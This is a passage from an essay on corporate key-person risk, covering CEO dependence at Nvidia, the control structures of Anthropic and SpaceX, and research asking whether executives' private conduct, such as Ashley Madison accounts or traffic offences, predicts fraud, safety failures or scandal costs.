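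Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large.

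To check whether bad company results had caused the illness, the researchers looked only at conditions unrelated to stress. They also looked at only the deadliest diseases, which few people would put off treating, in case executives had waited for a quiet period before seeking treatment. The findings were similar both times.

They also found large effects where power was concentrated, as in family firms and firms without a board. This somewhat supports the idea that a company's dependence on its leader varies with how it is organised. But the firms were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches. The head of such a firm may deal personally with its main customers, so the 5.8% figure does not apply to a company like Nvidia.

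*Do CEOs Matter?*, an earlier working paper (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010), linked declines in company performance to the deaths of chief executives and of their immediate family members, but not to the deaths of board members. A bereavement can affect the company even though it is as private as an affair and involves no fault.

For large public companies, the best evidence comes from sudden deaths. Researchers use an event study, which measures how far a share price moves on news beyond what the market explains:

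abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement.

If a share that normally moves with the market falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%, its abnormal return is −3%.

*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) identifies 449 deaths of serving chief executives at American public companies between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 152 were sudden, for example from car accidents. The average abnormal return over the four days around a sudden death was about −1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier studies with smaller samples had mostly found the same, which could suggest that chief executives hardly matter.

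Reactions varied widely around the average. The share price fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. The gap was widest for founders, with shares falling by 5.9% on average when a young founder died and rising by 7.0% when an old one did. Shareholders' reactions also predicted failure over the following three years. Companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while those with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

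Some companies depend heavily on their leader, and others would be worth more without theirs. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders may have more control or be harder to remove, which would magnify the effect of both good and bad founders. A founder who seems indispensable may just be hard to remove.

Both kinds of study measure what a company loses when its leader is absent. Key-person risk also includes a leader who is compromised and still at work, which may be worse because that person can keep signing contracts and approving sales. Neither kind of study measures safety. A company could estimate the safety risk more directly by listing what its chief executive can do alone. At the company that writes flight-control software, for example, directors might ask which releases would stop if the chief executive spent ten days in hospital, and which secrets they could give away without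 anyone noticing.

### What Nvidia's share price can and cannot show

Nvidia's shares fell sharply when Jensen Huang resigned and rose by about 30% when he returned. Based on average share-price reactions to chief executives' sudden deaths, Nvidia should have been fairly safe. Shares rose by 1.6% at large companies and by 0.7% at those listed for more than six years. At 63, Huang was neither among the young chief executives whose deaths hurt share prices nor among the old ones whose deaths raised them. Such a large movement therefore suggests that Nvidia was unusually dependent on him, although characteristics such as company size and the chief executive's age explained only a small part of the variation between companies.

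It is still a poor measurement, for reasons that have little to do with the size of the movement:

- Huang did not die in an accident. His resignation came with news about his conduct and with investigations that might have hurt Nvidia whether he stayed or left.
- His return came with the board's statement that senior officials had reassured it about national security. Some of the rise may reflect relief about export rules.
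- Investors had partly expected both events. If they already put the chance of his return at 50%, the rise would show only half of what they thought he was worth.
- The rest of the market rose too. An event study would subtract that rise, but Nvidia is so large that its own news probably caused much of it.

These errors push in different directions, so nobody can correct for them by adjusting the figure up or down.

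Patel reads the rise as evidence of hype, since "nothing about the company's prospects had changed". The study of sudden deaths is some evidence against this, because shareholders there were on average right about which leaders mattered. But those shareholders were reacting to a death, while Nvidia's were also reacting to a president's campaign and a nervous market for AI shares. Even if the 30% was mostly hype, the directors had to deal with it, because a company whose investors wrongly believe it needs one man still loses money when he goes.

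### Dependence raises the stakes on both sides

Key-person risk is a reason both to examine a leader more closely and to hesitate before removing them. In the earlier comparison of costs, removing the reactor operator's chief executive cost $1 billion and was worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. If the company would instead lose $100 billion without that person, removal would have to cut the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. Hardly any finding about a person's private life could justify expecting so large a reduction, so the board could learn more about its leader and still be unable to act on it.

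The fourth position therefore conflicts less with the others than it appears to. A nexus test is of little use to directors who cannot risk removing the leader, and a credible successor reduces that risk. However, the leader usually has the most influence over whether a successor emerges, and has little to gain from one.

### Nvidia's flat structure and long-serving board

Huang had dozens of direct reports and few layers of management. He has said this lets Nvidia respond quickly to changes in technology. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, thinks he may also have wanted to prevent internal politics. She told Lin (*‘Stay, with less’*, 2026) that the structure could work in a small organisation but that Nvidia had outgrown it. Over time, she said, it suppressed "the emergence of potential successors" and consolidated Huang's power.

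When the scandal broke, Nvidia had not named a successor or published a succession plan. This is common. *Nvidia CEO affair sparks spy probe, with no successor in sight* (Hines, 2026) cites a survey in which only 22% of American human resources leaders said they had a formal plan in 2025. Unlike Nvidia, most of their employers do not supply technology that governments restrict for military reasons.

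Pozner also doubted that the directors could hold Huang to account. Of the eleven board members, Huang and two others had served since 1993, a fourth since 1997, and a fifth since 1993 apart from about two years. Nvidia classed everyone except Huang as independent. Pozner called it a "captive board" and said its members had become billionaires through the company and could not act as outsiders. The board had no chair. Huang and the lead independent director, Stephen Neal, set the agenda for meetings, and management prepared the information that directors received. Neal could, however, call the independent directors together without Huang.

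Events only partly supported her view. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation the day after her remarks appeared, which a wholly captive board would hardly have allowed, but the directors took him back eleven days later. In the same article, Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University had predicted that the outcome would be "stay, with less", meaning that Huang would keep his job under closer supervision. His prediction was wrong at first but close to the eventual result, with Huang back alongside a new chair and a new security committee.

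### What a board can change

Schloetzer suggested a clear second-in-command, more openness about succession and some new directors. A succession plan needs at least a named person who can take over immediately and a few people in training for the longer term. Nvidia had no public plan, but Colette Kress took over at once. Eleven days were too few to show whether she could have run the company for years, and the record quarter it reported during that time was Huang's work.

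A strong deputy gives directors someone they have watched making decisions and gives employees another person to take bad news to. The risk is that two ambitious people divide the company between them, or that the deputy tires of waiting and joins a competitor.

An independent chair takes control of the agenda from the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to oversee. How much this achieves depends on who the chair is. Nvidia gave the post to Harvey Jones, who is formally independent but is the kind of director Pozner had in mind, having sat on the board with Huang for 33 years.

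Even with these measures in place, a compromised leader could immediately hand over a design. To prevent that, a company has to limit what the leader can see or approve alone. The measures also fail if the leader can replace the directors, so the last remedy is to give someone else control rights, meaning the votes that elect and remove directors.

Technology companies have mostly been moving toward more dependence on a single leader. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Such shares usually give founders extra votes, which let them resist removal by the board. This has not obviously hurt investors. Since 1980,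 technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have slightly trailed. But founders can demand extra votes only when investors are eager to buy, so stronger companies may simply be more likely to have these shares.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has tried to divide control between its founders and outsiders. It described the arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public.

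The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and its single share carries no right to profits. In October the trust had one vacant seat and four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold another special share through a holding company. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. If no majority of the founders agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

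Suppose, purely hypothetically, that the directors learned that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was being blackmailed. He could not protect himself with his own votes, because he has only one voice among seven in the founders' company and directors elected by the trust could form a majority without him. This makes the company less dependent on one person.

The details weaken it. Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, is the company's president, a co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the directors under the rules that applied before the share sale. The trust had four of the board's seven seats but had filled only three. Until the fourth was filled, the trust had chosen only half of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

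The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded that they can do so if the employees join them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He expects the founders to largely run the company for as long as they like, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot fully check how secure the trust's powers are.

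The structure has not removed key-person risk either. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the notable risks that Anthropic warns investors about. Dividing votes among several people does little to change whom customers and officials associate with the company.

### What SpaceX tells investors about Elon Musk

SpaceX launches rockets, runs the Starlink satellite network and, since its merger with xAI in February 2026, develops AI models. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, the company says it is "highly dependent" on Musk and warns that the search for a successor could be "lengthy and uncertain". It has no key-person life insurance on him, though such a policy would pay out only after a death and would not help if a leader were compromised.

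Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX. Only holders of a special class of shares that carry ten votes each can remove him from the board or as chief executive and chairman, and he owns most of those shares. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* puts his share of the total vote at 85%. SpaceX also said it would use exemptions from stock exchange rules requiring fully independent committees for pay and for choosing directors.

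| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects most directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Holders of the ten-vote shares, chiefly Musk |
| Who controls other shareholder votes | Seven co-founders jointly | Musk |
| Who chairs the board | Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder | Musk |
| What ends founder control | Fewer than three founders left in their company for 90 days | Musk giving up enough of his shares |

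SpaceX has already suffered for something its founder did elsewhere. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations of Brazilian law by X, the social network. SpaceX did not own X at the time, and Musk was the only connection between the two companies. SpaceX warns that this could happen again. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) argues that his outside entanglements could threaten the company's government business, which brought in about a fifth of its revenue in 2025.

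Law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* that the lack of constraints on Musk should worry even people who rate his talents very highly, though many investors regard his freedom as an advantage. One reason is that admirers are judging Musk as he is now, but he will still hold the votes if he becomes ill, loses interest or comes under someone's influence. His character is close to being the only safeguard at a company arranged like this, and directors who found something alarming in his private life could not remove him without his consent.

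### People still run the structures

One objection to the fourth position is that a trust or committee is only as good as its members. At Anthropic, the existing trustees elect new ones. If they are timid or too fond of the founders, their legal powers will not matter much. Formal power can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

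Anthropic justifies its founders' control by citing their personal qualities. Its filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reproduces a Reuters report. Anthropic therefore has little basis for objecting when others ask what the founders are like.

Sharing power also protects decisions better than it protects secrets. If each of seven founders independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, a bad decision that needs four compromised founders has about a one in 190,000 chance of passing. But if all seven know a secret that any one of them could give away, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 13%, compared with 2% if a single leader had kept it alone. The assumption of independence is also generous for people who founded a company together and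 share many friends and loyalties.

Character therefore matters most where a company's structure leaves someone free to override others, outlast them or act without their knowledge. A board could use this to decide how much to ask about a chief executive's private conduct. For example, directors have less need to know about the chief executive's debts if two other people must approve every release of the flight-control software than if the chief executive can release it alone.

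Reform is also slow, and it often needs the agreement of the person whose power it would reduce. When Huang resigned, Nvidia's directors could not produce a successor because the company had gone years without developing one. At SpaceX, a rule allowing directors to remove Musk would need his votes, so investors would have to hope he was willing to limit his own power.

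## Does private conduct predict conduct at work?

Directors who treat a chief executive's private conduct as a sign of character are predicting that someone who deceives a spouse or ignores speed limits is more likely than other people to deceive a board or ignore a safety rule. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction, first on schoolchildren and later on police officers, financial advisers and executives. On the whole they have found a fairly weak connection, and most of the evidence on executives concerns financial misconduct.

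### Is honesty a single trait?

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat in tests and games, take small sums of money and lie, all in settings where they thought they would get away with it. A child who copied answers in class was only slightly more likely than others to steal or lie elsewhere, a weaker link than we would expect if honesty were a single trait. The correlation between one kind of honesty test and another was typically about 0.2, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

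The psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed the wider research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that measures of personality rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in behavior (0.3 squared). People behaved much more consistently when the same situation recurred.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such results to defend situationism. Harman argued in 1999 that people tend to attribute others' actions to character and overlook the circumstances. In a 1973 experiment, students at a theological seminary walked past a man slumped in a doorway, apparently in distress. Only 10% of those who thought they were late stopped to help, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), accepted that people have narrow traits, which hold steady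 within one kind of situation. On his view, a chief executive could be reliably honest with auditors but reliably dishonest about extramarital affairs.

The main reply came from the psychologist Seymour Epstein, who argued in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of anyone. One exam question reveals little about a student's mathematics, but a hundred reveal a lot. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at *r*, then the averages of two separate sets of *k* occasions correlate at

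*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation between any two tests (*r*) is 0.2, the correlation between average scores on two sets of ten tests is 0.71. People who behave honestly on average in one set therefore tend to do so in the other, even though no single test predicts another well.

This is of limited help to a board. Directors usually hear about one or two private episodes, not ten, and they worry about how the executive will act on a single occasion, such as when an engineer calls at night about a possible crack in a cooling pipe. On the same assumptions, the average of ten occasions correlates with one further occasion at only about 0.38, and even a complete record of past conduct would correlate with it at no more than 0.45.

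### The Ashley Madison study

Infidelity is hard to study because people hide it, and those who get caught may differ from those who don't. In 2015 hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a website that arranged affairs for married people. The records covered 36 million accounts, including those of about a million Americans who had paid to use the site. *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) used these records to test whether people who misbehave at work are more likely to have had an account.

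The researchers, who work in finance, looked for people whose name and address matched the billing details of a credit card used on the site. They then compared people who had a record of misconduct to similar people who did not.

| People with a record of misconduct | Comparison group | Paid accounts, misconduct group | Paid accounts, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 Chicago police officers | Officers in the same district, of similar age and experience | 2.9% | 1.3% |
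| 1,319 financial advisers | Advisers at the same firm in the same county, with similar experience | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 613 defendants in securities cases | Financial advisers in the same county, of the same sex and similar age | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 569 defendants in securities cases | Chief executives and finance chiefs working within 50 miles, of the same sex and similar age | 4.0% | 1.8% |

The police officers, all men, had at least one upheld complaint or at least five complaints in total between 2010 and 2018. The advisers, also all men, had a record in 2015 or 2016 of misconduct such as a settled customer dispute or a dismissal after allegations. The defendants faced civil suits in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged insider trading, Ponzi schemes or other fraud. Paid accounts were roughly twice as common among people with a record of misconduct in every comparison,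 although the difference between defendants and advisers was only weakly significant.

A wider measure, which added unpaid accounts matched by email address, gave similar results. The gap on that measure also grew with the number of complaints against a police officer. Officers with ten or more complaints were 8.3 percentage points more likely to have an account than their matched colleagues. For those with five or fewer, the gap was 2.3 points and could have been due to chance. The police results held when the researchers excluded domestic abuse and other off-duty complaints, so they do not only reflect a link between different kinds of private misconduct.

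For executives, the researchers compared companies year by year. They found paid accounts for 47 of 2,654 chief executives and 48 of 2,797 finance chiefs who worked at American public companies between 2008 and 2014. They then checked whether each company had faced a securities class action (a lawsuit on behalf of investors) or had misstated its financial statements. In an average year, one or the other happened at 5.6% of companies. The figure was about 5.6 percentage points higher where the chief executive or finance chief had already paid to use the site, after adjusting for factors such as company size, profitability, debt and executives' ages.

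That roughly doubles the risk, but the estimate is based on fewer than a hundred executives. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 9 percentage points, so the true effect could be modest or much larger than a doubling.

Company culture does not seem to explain the link. A lax company might attract unfaithful people and also tolerate false accounting, but then misconduct should also have been linked to other senior executives' accounts on the site. Griffin and colleagues found no such link, although 159 other executives had paid accounts. Among financial advisers, misconduct was related to a person's own use of the site but not to the firm's overall rate of use. Adjusting for differences between states and industries reduced the estimate for companies only slightly, to 5.0 points, and adjusting for executives' legal records made little difference.

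Publicity cannot explain the result either. The company data end in 2014, the year before the leak, so the lawsuits were not a reaction to it. News searches also found no press reports connecting the executives with the site. The study is therefore more useful for judging character than studies of public scandals, in which the scandal itself may cause some of the later trouble.

An earlier draft, *Do Personal Ethics Influence Corporate Ethics?* (2016), identified fewer of the account holders. It found that those executives' companies were nearly three times as likely to have an infraction as closely matched companies. The published study repeated the matching and reported results similar to its main estimate.

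### What the leaked data cannot show

Griffin and colleagues conclude that their findings "cut against the common view that ethics are predominantly situational". That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Someone going through a divorce or in serious debt might join the website and cut corners at work in the same year, then never do either again. Their circumstances, rather than a lasting trait, would explain the connection between their private and professional conduct. The checks the researchers describe deal mainly with companies, regions and careers, so they would not rule this out.

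The study cannot fully rule out selection. A company already inclined to mislead investors may prefer leaders with few scruples, in which case its choice of leader is partly a symptom of the company's problem. The order of events is also unclear for the police officers, since some complaints may have come before the officer joined the site.

The connection is also too weak to refute situationism. The difference in paid accounts between the two groups of police officers amounts to a correlation of only about 0.06, partly because so few officers had accounts. But Hartshorne and May, whose work situationists cite, found higher correlations, of around 0.2. A situationist can accept that private and professional conduct are slightly connected and still think circumstances matter far more.

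A payment to one website is also a narrow measure of infidelity. The 2019 study cites estimates that 20 to 40% of men and 20 to 25% of women have an affair at some point in their lives, but only about 1 to 4% of the people in its matched groups had paid accounts. The comparison groups must include many people who had affairs without using the site. If all infidelity predicts misconduct, the study understates the link. But if the link holds only for people who pay a website to arrange affairs, it can't be used to judge a chief executive who had an affair without one. A payment also doesn't prove that an affair took place. According to the 2016 draft, the median executive with an account had spent $173.

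According to the 2016 draft, Grieser and colleagues used the same leak but counted accounts registered with company email addresses. They found more unethical behaviour, innovation and risk-taking at companies with more accounts. This appears to conflict with the finding that a firm's overall rate of use was unrelated to misconduct by its financial advisers, perhaps because the two methods identify different people. Only 4 of the 214 executives whom Griffin and colleagues matched to payments had used a work email address.

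Past conduct at work predicts later conduct at work better than private conduct does. Earlier research cited by Griffin and colleagues found that financial advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as other advisers to engage in misconduct. Advisers with a paid Ashley Madison account had about twice the odds of misconduct, and roughly three times the odds if they had no earlier misconduct on their record. Private conduct may therefore be most informative about people with clean work records, which gives some support to Dey's view that boards should look beyond a candidate's career.

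### Legal records and luxury goods

Speeding convictions and expensive houses appear in American public records, so boards can find them much more easily than affairs. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, examined whether such facts predict false accounts. They treated legal offences, from traffic violations to drink-driving and domestic violence, as a sign of weak self-control and low regard for the law. According to Dey, private investigators helped search the records of more than 1,000 American executives, and 18% of the chief executives had at least one offence.

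The researchers treated owning luxury goods as a sign that an executive was not frugal. They classed executives as materialistic, in Dey's term, if they owned a home worth at least twice the local median, a car worth more than $75,000 or a boat longer than 25 feet. They expected frugal chief executives to keep tighter control of their companies.

| | Executive personally named for fraud | Fraud by other insiders | Unintentional reporting errors |
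|---|---|---|---|
| Legal record | More likely | No link found | No link found |
| Luxury goods | No link found | More likely | More likely |

Executives with legal records were more likely to commit fraud themselves, or at least to be named for it by the SEC. Under materialistic chief executives, meaning those who owned luxury goods, control over other people gradually loosened, and both fraud by others and honest mistakes became more common the longer the chief executive stayed. Their companies also tended to appoint materialistic finance chiefs, link more of executives' pay to the share price and have boards that monitored less. Directors can change executive pay and board monitoring without judging how the chief executive spends money in private.

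Dey writes that companies whose chief executive had a legal record were more than twice as likely to be involved in fraud, and that those chief executives were seven times as likely to be personally named. Minor offences such as traffic violations were also more common among chief executives at the fraud companies. Firms that follow the British guidance, which no longer mentions minor driving offences, may therefore ignore information that has some predictive value.

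A board cannot tell from these ratios how likely fraud is. Davidson and colleagues started with companies where fraud had occurred and found similar companies for comparison, so fraud was far more common in their sample than in ordinary business. They acknowledge this and add that their samples were small because background checks are expensive.

They also counted only misreporting that authorities had detected. A careless person may be more likely both to get a speeding ticket and to be caught falsifying accounts, while a careful fraudster may avoid both. The Ashley Madison leak is better evidence in this respect because it exposed account holders whether or not anyone had suspected them. But the misconduct that Griffin and colleagues studied also had to come to someone's attention. Davidson and colleagues tried several methods to account for detection and for the possibility that certain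 companies attract certain executives, and their results held.

### Insider trading, banks and Russian traffic fines

In a later paper, *Executives' Legal Records and the Deterrent Effect of Corporate Governance*, Dey and colleagues compared the profits that executives at the same company made from trading its shares. Comparing executives within a company controls for many of the differences between companies. Such trades can be legal, but unusually good timing suggests that the executive used inside knowledge. Executives with legal records made significantly larger profits than colleagues without records, and the profits rose with the seriousness of the offence.

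Many companies ban executives from trading at sensitive times, such as just before results. These bans reduced the profits of executives who had only traffic offences but had no apparent effect on the profits of those with serious offences, who were also more likely to trade during the banned periods and to report their trades late. This is evidence against the view that good rules make character unimportant. But a trading ban is a weak control because an executive can ignore it. A company that requires two signatures before releasing software does not depend in the same way on either person's respect for the rule.

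Dey and colleagues also studied about 300 banks. Dey reports that those with materialistic chief executives had laxer risk management and a greater threat of heavy losses, but also earned higher returns. Directors who looked only at returns might have preferred the riskier banks. This trade-off is familiar in banking, and the study does not show that the chief executives' taste for luxury caused it, since ambitious banks may be more likely to hire people who like money.

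Evidence from Russia also links private conduct to conduct at work. Mironov, cited in the 2016 draft by Griffin and colleagues, found that Russian companies whose managers had more traffic violations also diverted more income. Because Mironov used different data from a country with much weaker law enforcement, the American results for legal records are less likely to reflect only the habits of one regulator. The Russian study does not confirm the result for infidelity, which is a different kind of conduct and usually legal.

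### How often a warning sign would be wrong

People with a private warning sign can be about twice as likely as others to commit misconduct, even if most of them never do. In an invented example, 50 out of 1,000 executives will commit serious misconduct. A warning sign, such as a record of deceit outside work, appears in 10 of those 50 and in 95 of the other 950.

| | Will commit serious misconduct | Will not | Total |
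|---|---|---|---|
| Has the marker | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Does not have it | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The marker flags 105 people, but only 10 of them commit serious misconduct, and it misses 40 others who do. The chance of serious misconduct rises from 5% to about 9.5% for someone with the marker and falls only to about 4.5% for someone without it, so a clean private life is little reassurance. Dismissing everyone with the marker would remove 95 people who would have done nothing seriously wrong and leave most of the wrongdoers in their jobs.

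The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (how common the marker is among wrongdoers ÷ how common it is among others).

Here the marker is twice as common among wrongdoers as among others, so finding it in someone doubles the odds that they are a wrongdoer, from 1:19 to 2:19. Only that twofold ratio matters when using the marker to judge one person. How common the marker is determines how many wrongdoers can be identified by it.

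On that measure, the Ashley Madison data would make a very poor screening tool. If the rates for financial advisers applied to these 1,000 executives, about 15 would have paid accounts, and one or two of those would be wrongdoers. A board that screened for accounts would miss the other 48 or 49 of the 50 wrongdoers. A connection between infidelity and misconduct can be real and still barely help a board predict who will misbehave.

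Stronger evidence helps, but less than one might expect. If 5% of executives commit serious misconduct, two independent markers, each twice as common among wrongdoers, would raise the chance that an executive is one of them to about 17%. A single marker seven times as common among wrongdoers would raise it to about 27%. If only 5 in 1,000 executives would ever hide a lethal hazard, only about one in 100 of those with the original marker would do so. Nobody knows how many executives would hide such a hazard, but the share could well be lower than the share who commit financial misconduct.

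A board is judging one person whose work it already knows, not screening 1,000 strangers, and that can make private evidence more useful. Suppose an audit has given directors reason to think there is a 30% chance that the chief executive has hidden something. The same marker would raise that to about 46%, provided it is independent of whatever the auditors found. Private conduct is therefore more informative when there is already evidence of trouble at work, but in that case the directors have grounds for an inquiry anyway.

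A 9.5% chance of serious misconduct could easily justify checking a chief executive's expense claims or requiring a second approval for sensitive decisions, but it is a poor reason for dismissal unless the possible harm is enormous.

### From fraud to safety

No study found so far links executives' private conduct to accidents, product recalls or injuries. The evidence about executives mostly concerns false financial reports, insider trading and lawsuits, so applying it to a company that operates reactors or makes flight-control software is an inference.

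The closest evidence comes from *Corner Cutters*, a study which found that companies whose executives were aggressive about their personal taxes committed more regulatory violations, including underinvestment in workplace safety and environmental protection. Violations rose when such an executive joined a company and fell when one left. This makes company culture a less likely explanation, though a board that wants to cut costs may choose an aggressive executive for that reason. The link was weaker at companies with strong outside monitors, which gives some support to improving oversight rather than inspecting private lives. However, many violations never hurt anyone.

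There is direct evidence on accidents among pilots. *Driving-while-intoxicated history as a risk marker for general aviation pilots* (McCarthy, Grabowski and colleagues, 2005) followed 335,672 American pilots in general aviation, which is roughly all civilian flying outside the scheduled airlines. At the start, 3.4% had a history of drink-driving. Over the next several years, their risk of a crash was 43% higher than that of the other pilots, after adjustment for other differences (95% confidence interval 15% to 77%).

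Because so few pilots had a history of drink-driving, it accounted for only about 1.4% of the overall crash risk. Grounding all of them would have prevented very few crashes. The researchers considered drink-driving a valid marker of risk but thought the safety benefit of checking for it needed further study.

Drink-driving seems to be a much better predictor of accidents that involve alcohol. *DWI convictions linked higher risk alcohol related aircraft accidents* analysed 308,912 pilot records over ten years and found that convicted drink-drivers were about 3.5 times as likely as other pilots to have such an accident. The two studies used different data and methods, so the comparison is rough. But it fits Doris's idea of narrow traits, since someone who drinks before driving may well drink before flying. It also gives some support to a nexus test, because private conduct predicts best when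 it closely resembles the danger at work.

A chief executive has less direct control over accidents than a pilot does. OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries* describes Canadian research on 54 organisations, using data from 2,714 frontline workers and 1,398 supervisors. The researchers found that chief executives affect workers' safety largely through other managers, supervisors and the workers themselves. Any effect of a leader's character on accidents would have to pass through the same people, who might weaken it by refusing to cut corners or strengthen it by copying the boss.

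Companies led by people who had lived through severe natural disasters in childhood reported about 24% fewer workplace injuries than comparable companies, according to HR Law Canada's *CEOs who experience natural disasters are more likely to lead safer workplaces* (2026). Safety Solutions' *Do early-life natural disaster experiences shape safer workplaces?* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 500 chief executives. The researchers suggest that early hardship may foster empathy and a sense of responsibility. The finding makes it more plausible that something about the person in charge affects safety, but a childhood disaster is not conduct, so the study does not show that an affair or a speeding ticket predicts injuries.

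The findings on fraud may extend to some kinds of safety failure more than others. Hiding a known defect is similar to falsifying accounts, because both deceive people entitled to the truth in order to avoid a loss. Many accidents, however, begin with an honest mistake in design, maintenance or judgment. Davidson and colleagues found that a chief executive's legal record predicted deliberate fraud but not unintentional errors. If the same is true of safety, such a record is some evidence about whether a chief executive would disclose a known defect, but not about whether the company's engineers would overlook one.

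## What a personal scandal costs a company

A chief executive's private conduct can harm the company even if it is no guide to how that person works, because customers, staff, investors and officials may react when they learn of it.

### How a company loses reputational capital

*Opportunity Platforms and Safety Nets* (Fombrun, Gardberg and Barnett, 2000) calculates reputational capital as a company's market value minus its liquidation value and the value of its patents and know-how. A company loses this capital when customers buy elsewhere, good applicants look for other jobs, or raising money gets harder. A scandal may offend one group and leave another indifferent, so companies tend to repair the relationship they have damaged. *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) found that companies raised wages after a data breach only if the hackers had obtained employees'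 records.

Researchers estimate the loss with an event study, as they do for sudden deaths. They add up the share's abnormal returns over the days around the first news report. If a share does 1% worse than the market on the day before the report, 4% worse on the day itself and 1% better on the day after, the loss is 4%. They include the day before in case the news leaked. The total also covers expected legal bills, severance pay and the possible loss of a good leader, so researchers must subtract these to estimate the damage to reputation.

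### The study of managerial indiscretions

Cline, Walkling and Yore (2018), in *The consequences of managerial indiscretions*, applied this method to executives and directors accused of dishonesty, violence, substance abuse or sexual misconduct. They left out fraud and other offences committed in running the business. In a summary with the same title, Walkling, Cline and Yore (2017) describe 219 separate cases and 106 related observations. The cases date from 1978 to 2012 and range from assault to a chief executive's lie about his golf score at a charity event, according to Connecticut Public (2018).

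Companies lost an average of 1.6% of their value, or $110 million, when news of a personal scandal came out. If the accused was the chief executive, the average loss was 4.1%, or $226 million. The typical loss was much smaller. *The Agency Costs of Managerial Indiscretions* (Cline, Walkling and Yore, 2013), an earlier draft based on 301 cases, reported an average loss of $176 million but a median of only $3 million. A few very large losses raised the average. Hewlett-Packard, for example, lost up to $9.7 billion in 2010 over allegations about its chief executive, Mark Hurd. Hurd's departure became public at the same time, so part of that loss probably reflected the departure of a successful leader.

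The draft also breaks the results down by type of conduct, for all executives and directors together.

| Alleged conduct | Share of cases | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 48% | −0.8% |
| Dishonesty | 31% | −3.7% |
| Substance abuse | 12% | No significant change |
| Violence | 10% | −2.2% |

Dishonesty cost companies the most. Many of the scandals were not private in the sense used here, because the dishonesty category includes false qualifications, which deceive an employer, and the sexual category includes harassment claims and relationships with subordinates. A board therefore can't use the 4.1% figure to estimate the cost of a chief executive's affair with someone outside the company.

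The companies also did worse afterwards. *CEOs Behaving Badly*, a summary from Mississippi State University, where Cline teaches, reports that the median shareholder was 1.6% behind comparable investments after a month and 10% behind after a year. Companies with an accused chief executive were 2.1% less likely to gain a major new customer in the following year and 5.1% less likely to start a new joint venture. In the draft, their operating return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to similar companies in the year the news came out, but there was no such fall when the accused was a director or a more junior executive.

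If the scandal had caused the whole loss, investors should have marked the shares down within days. The slow decline suggests that they underestimated the damage at first, or that these companies had other problems which came out later.

### Manipulated accounts and founders

One of those problems may have been misleading accounts. A company's reported profit includes accruals, such as sales it has recorded but not yet been paid for. Managers have some discretion over accruals and can use it to make a bad year look better. Cline and colleagues predicted each company's normal accruals from its sales growth and industry, and treated the rest as a sign of manipulation. In the draft, companies with an accused chief executive had unexplained accruals worth 4.9% of their assets. They were also more likely to face fraud charges from federal authorities.

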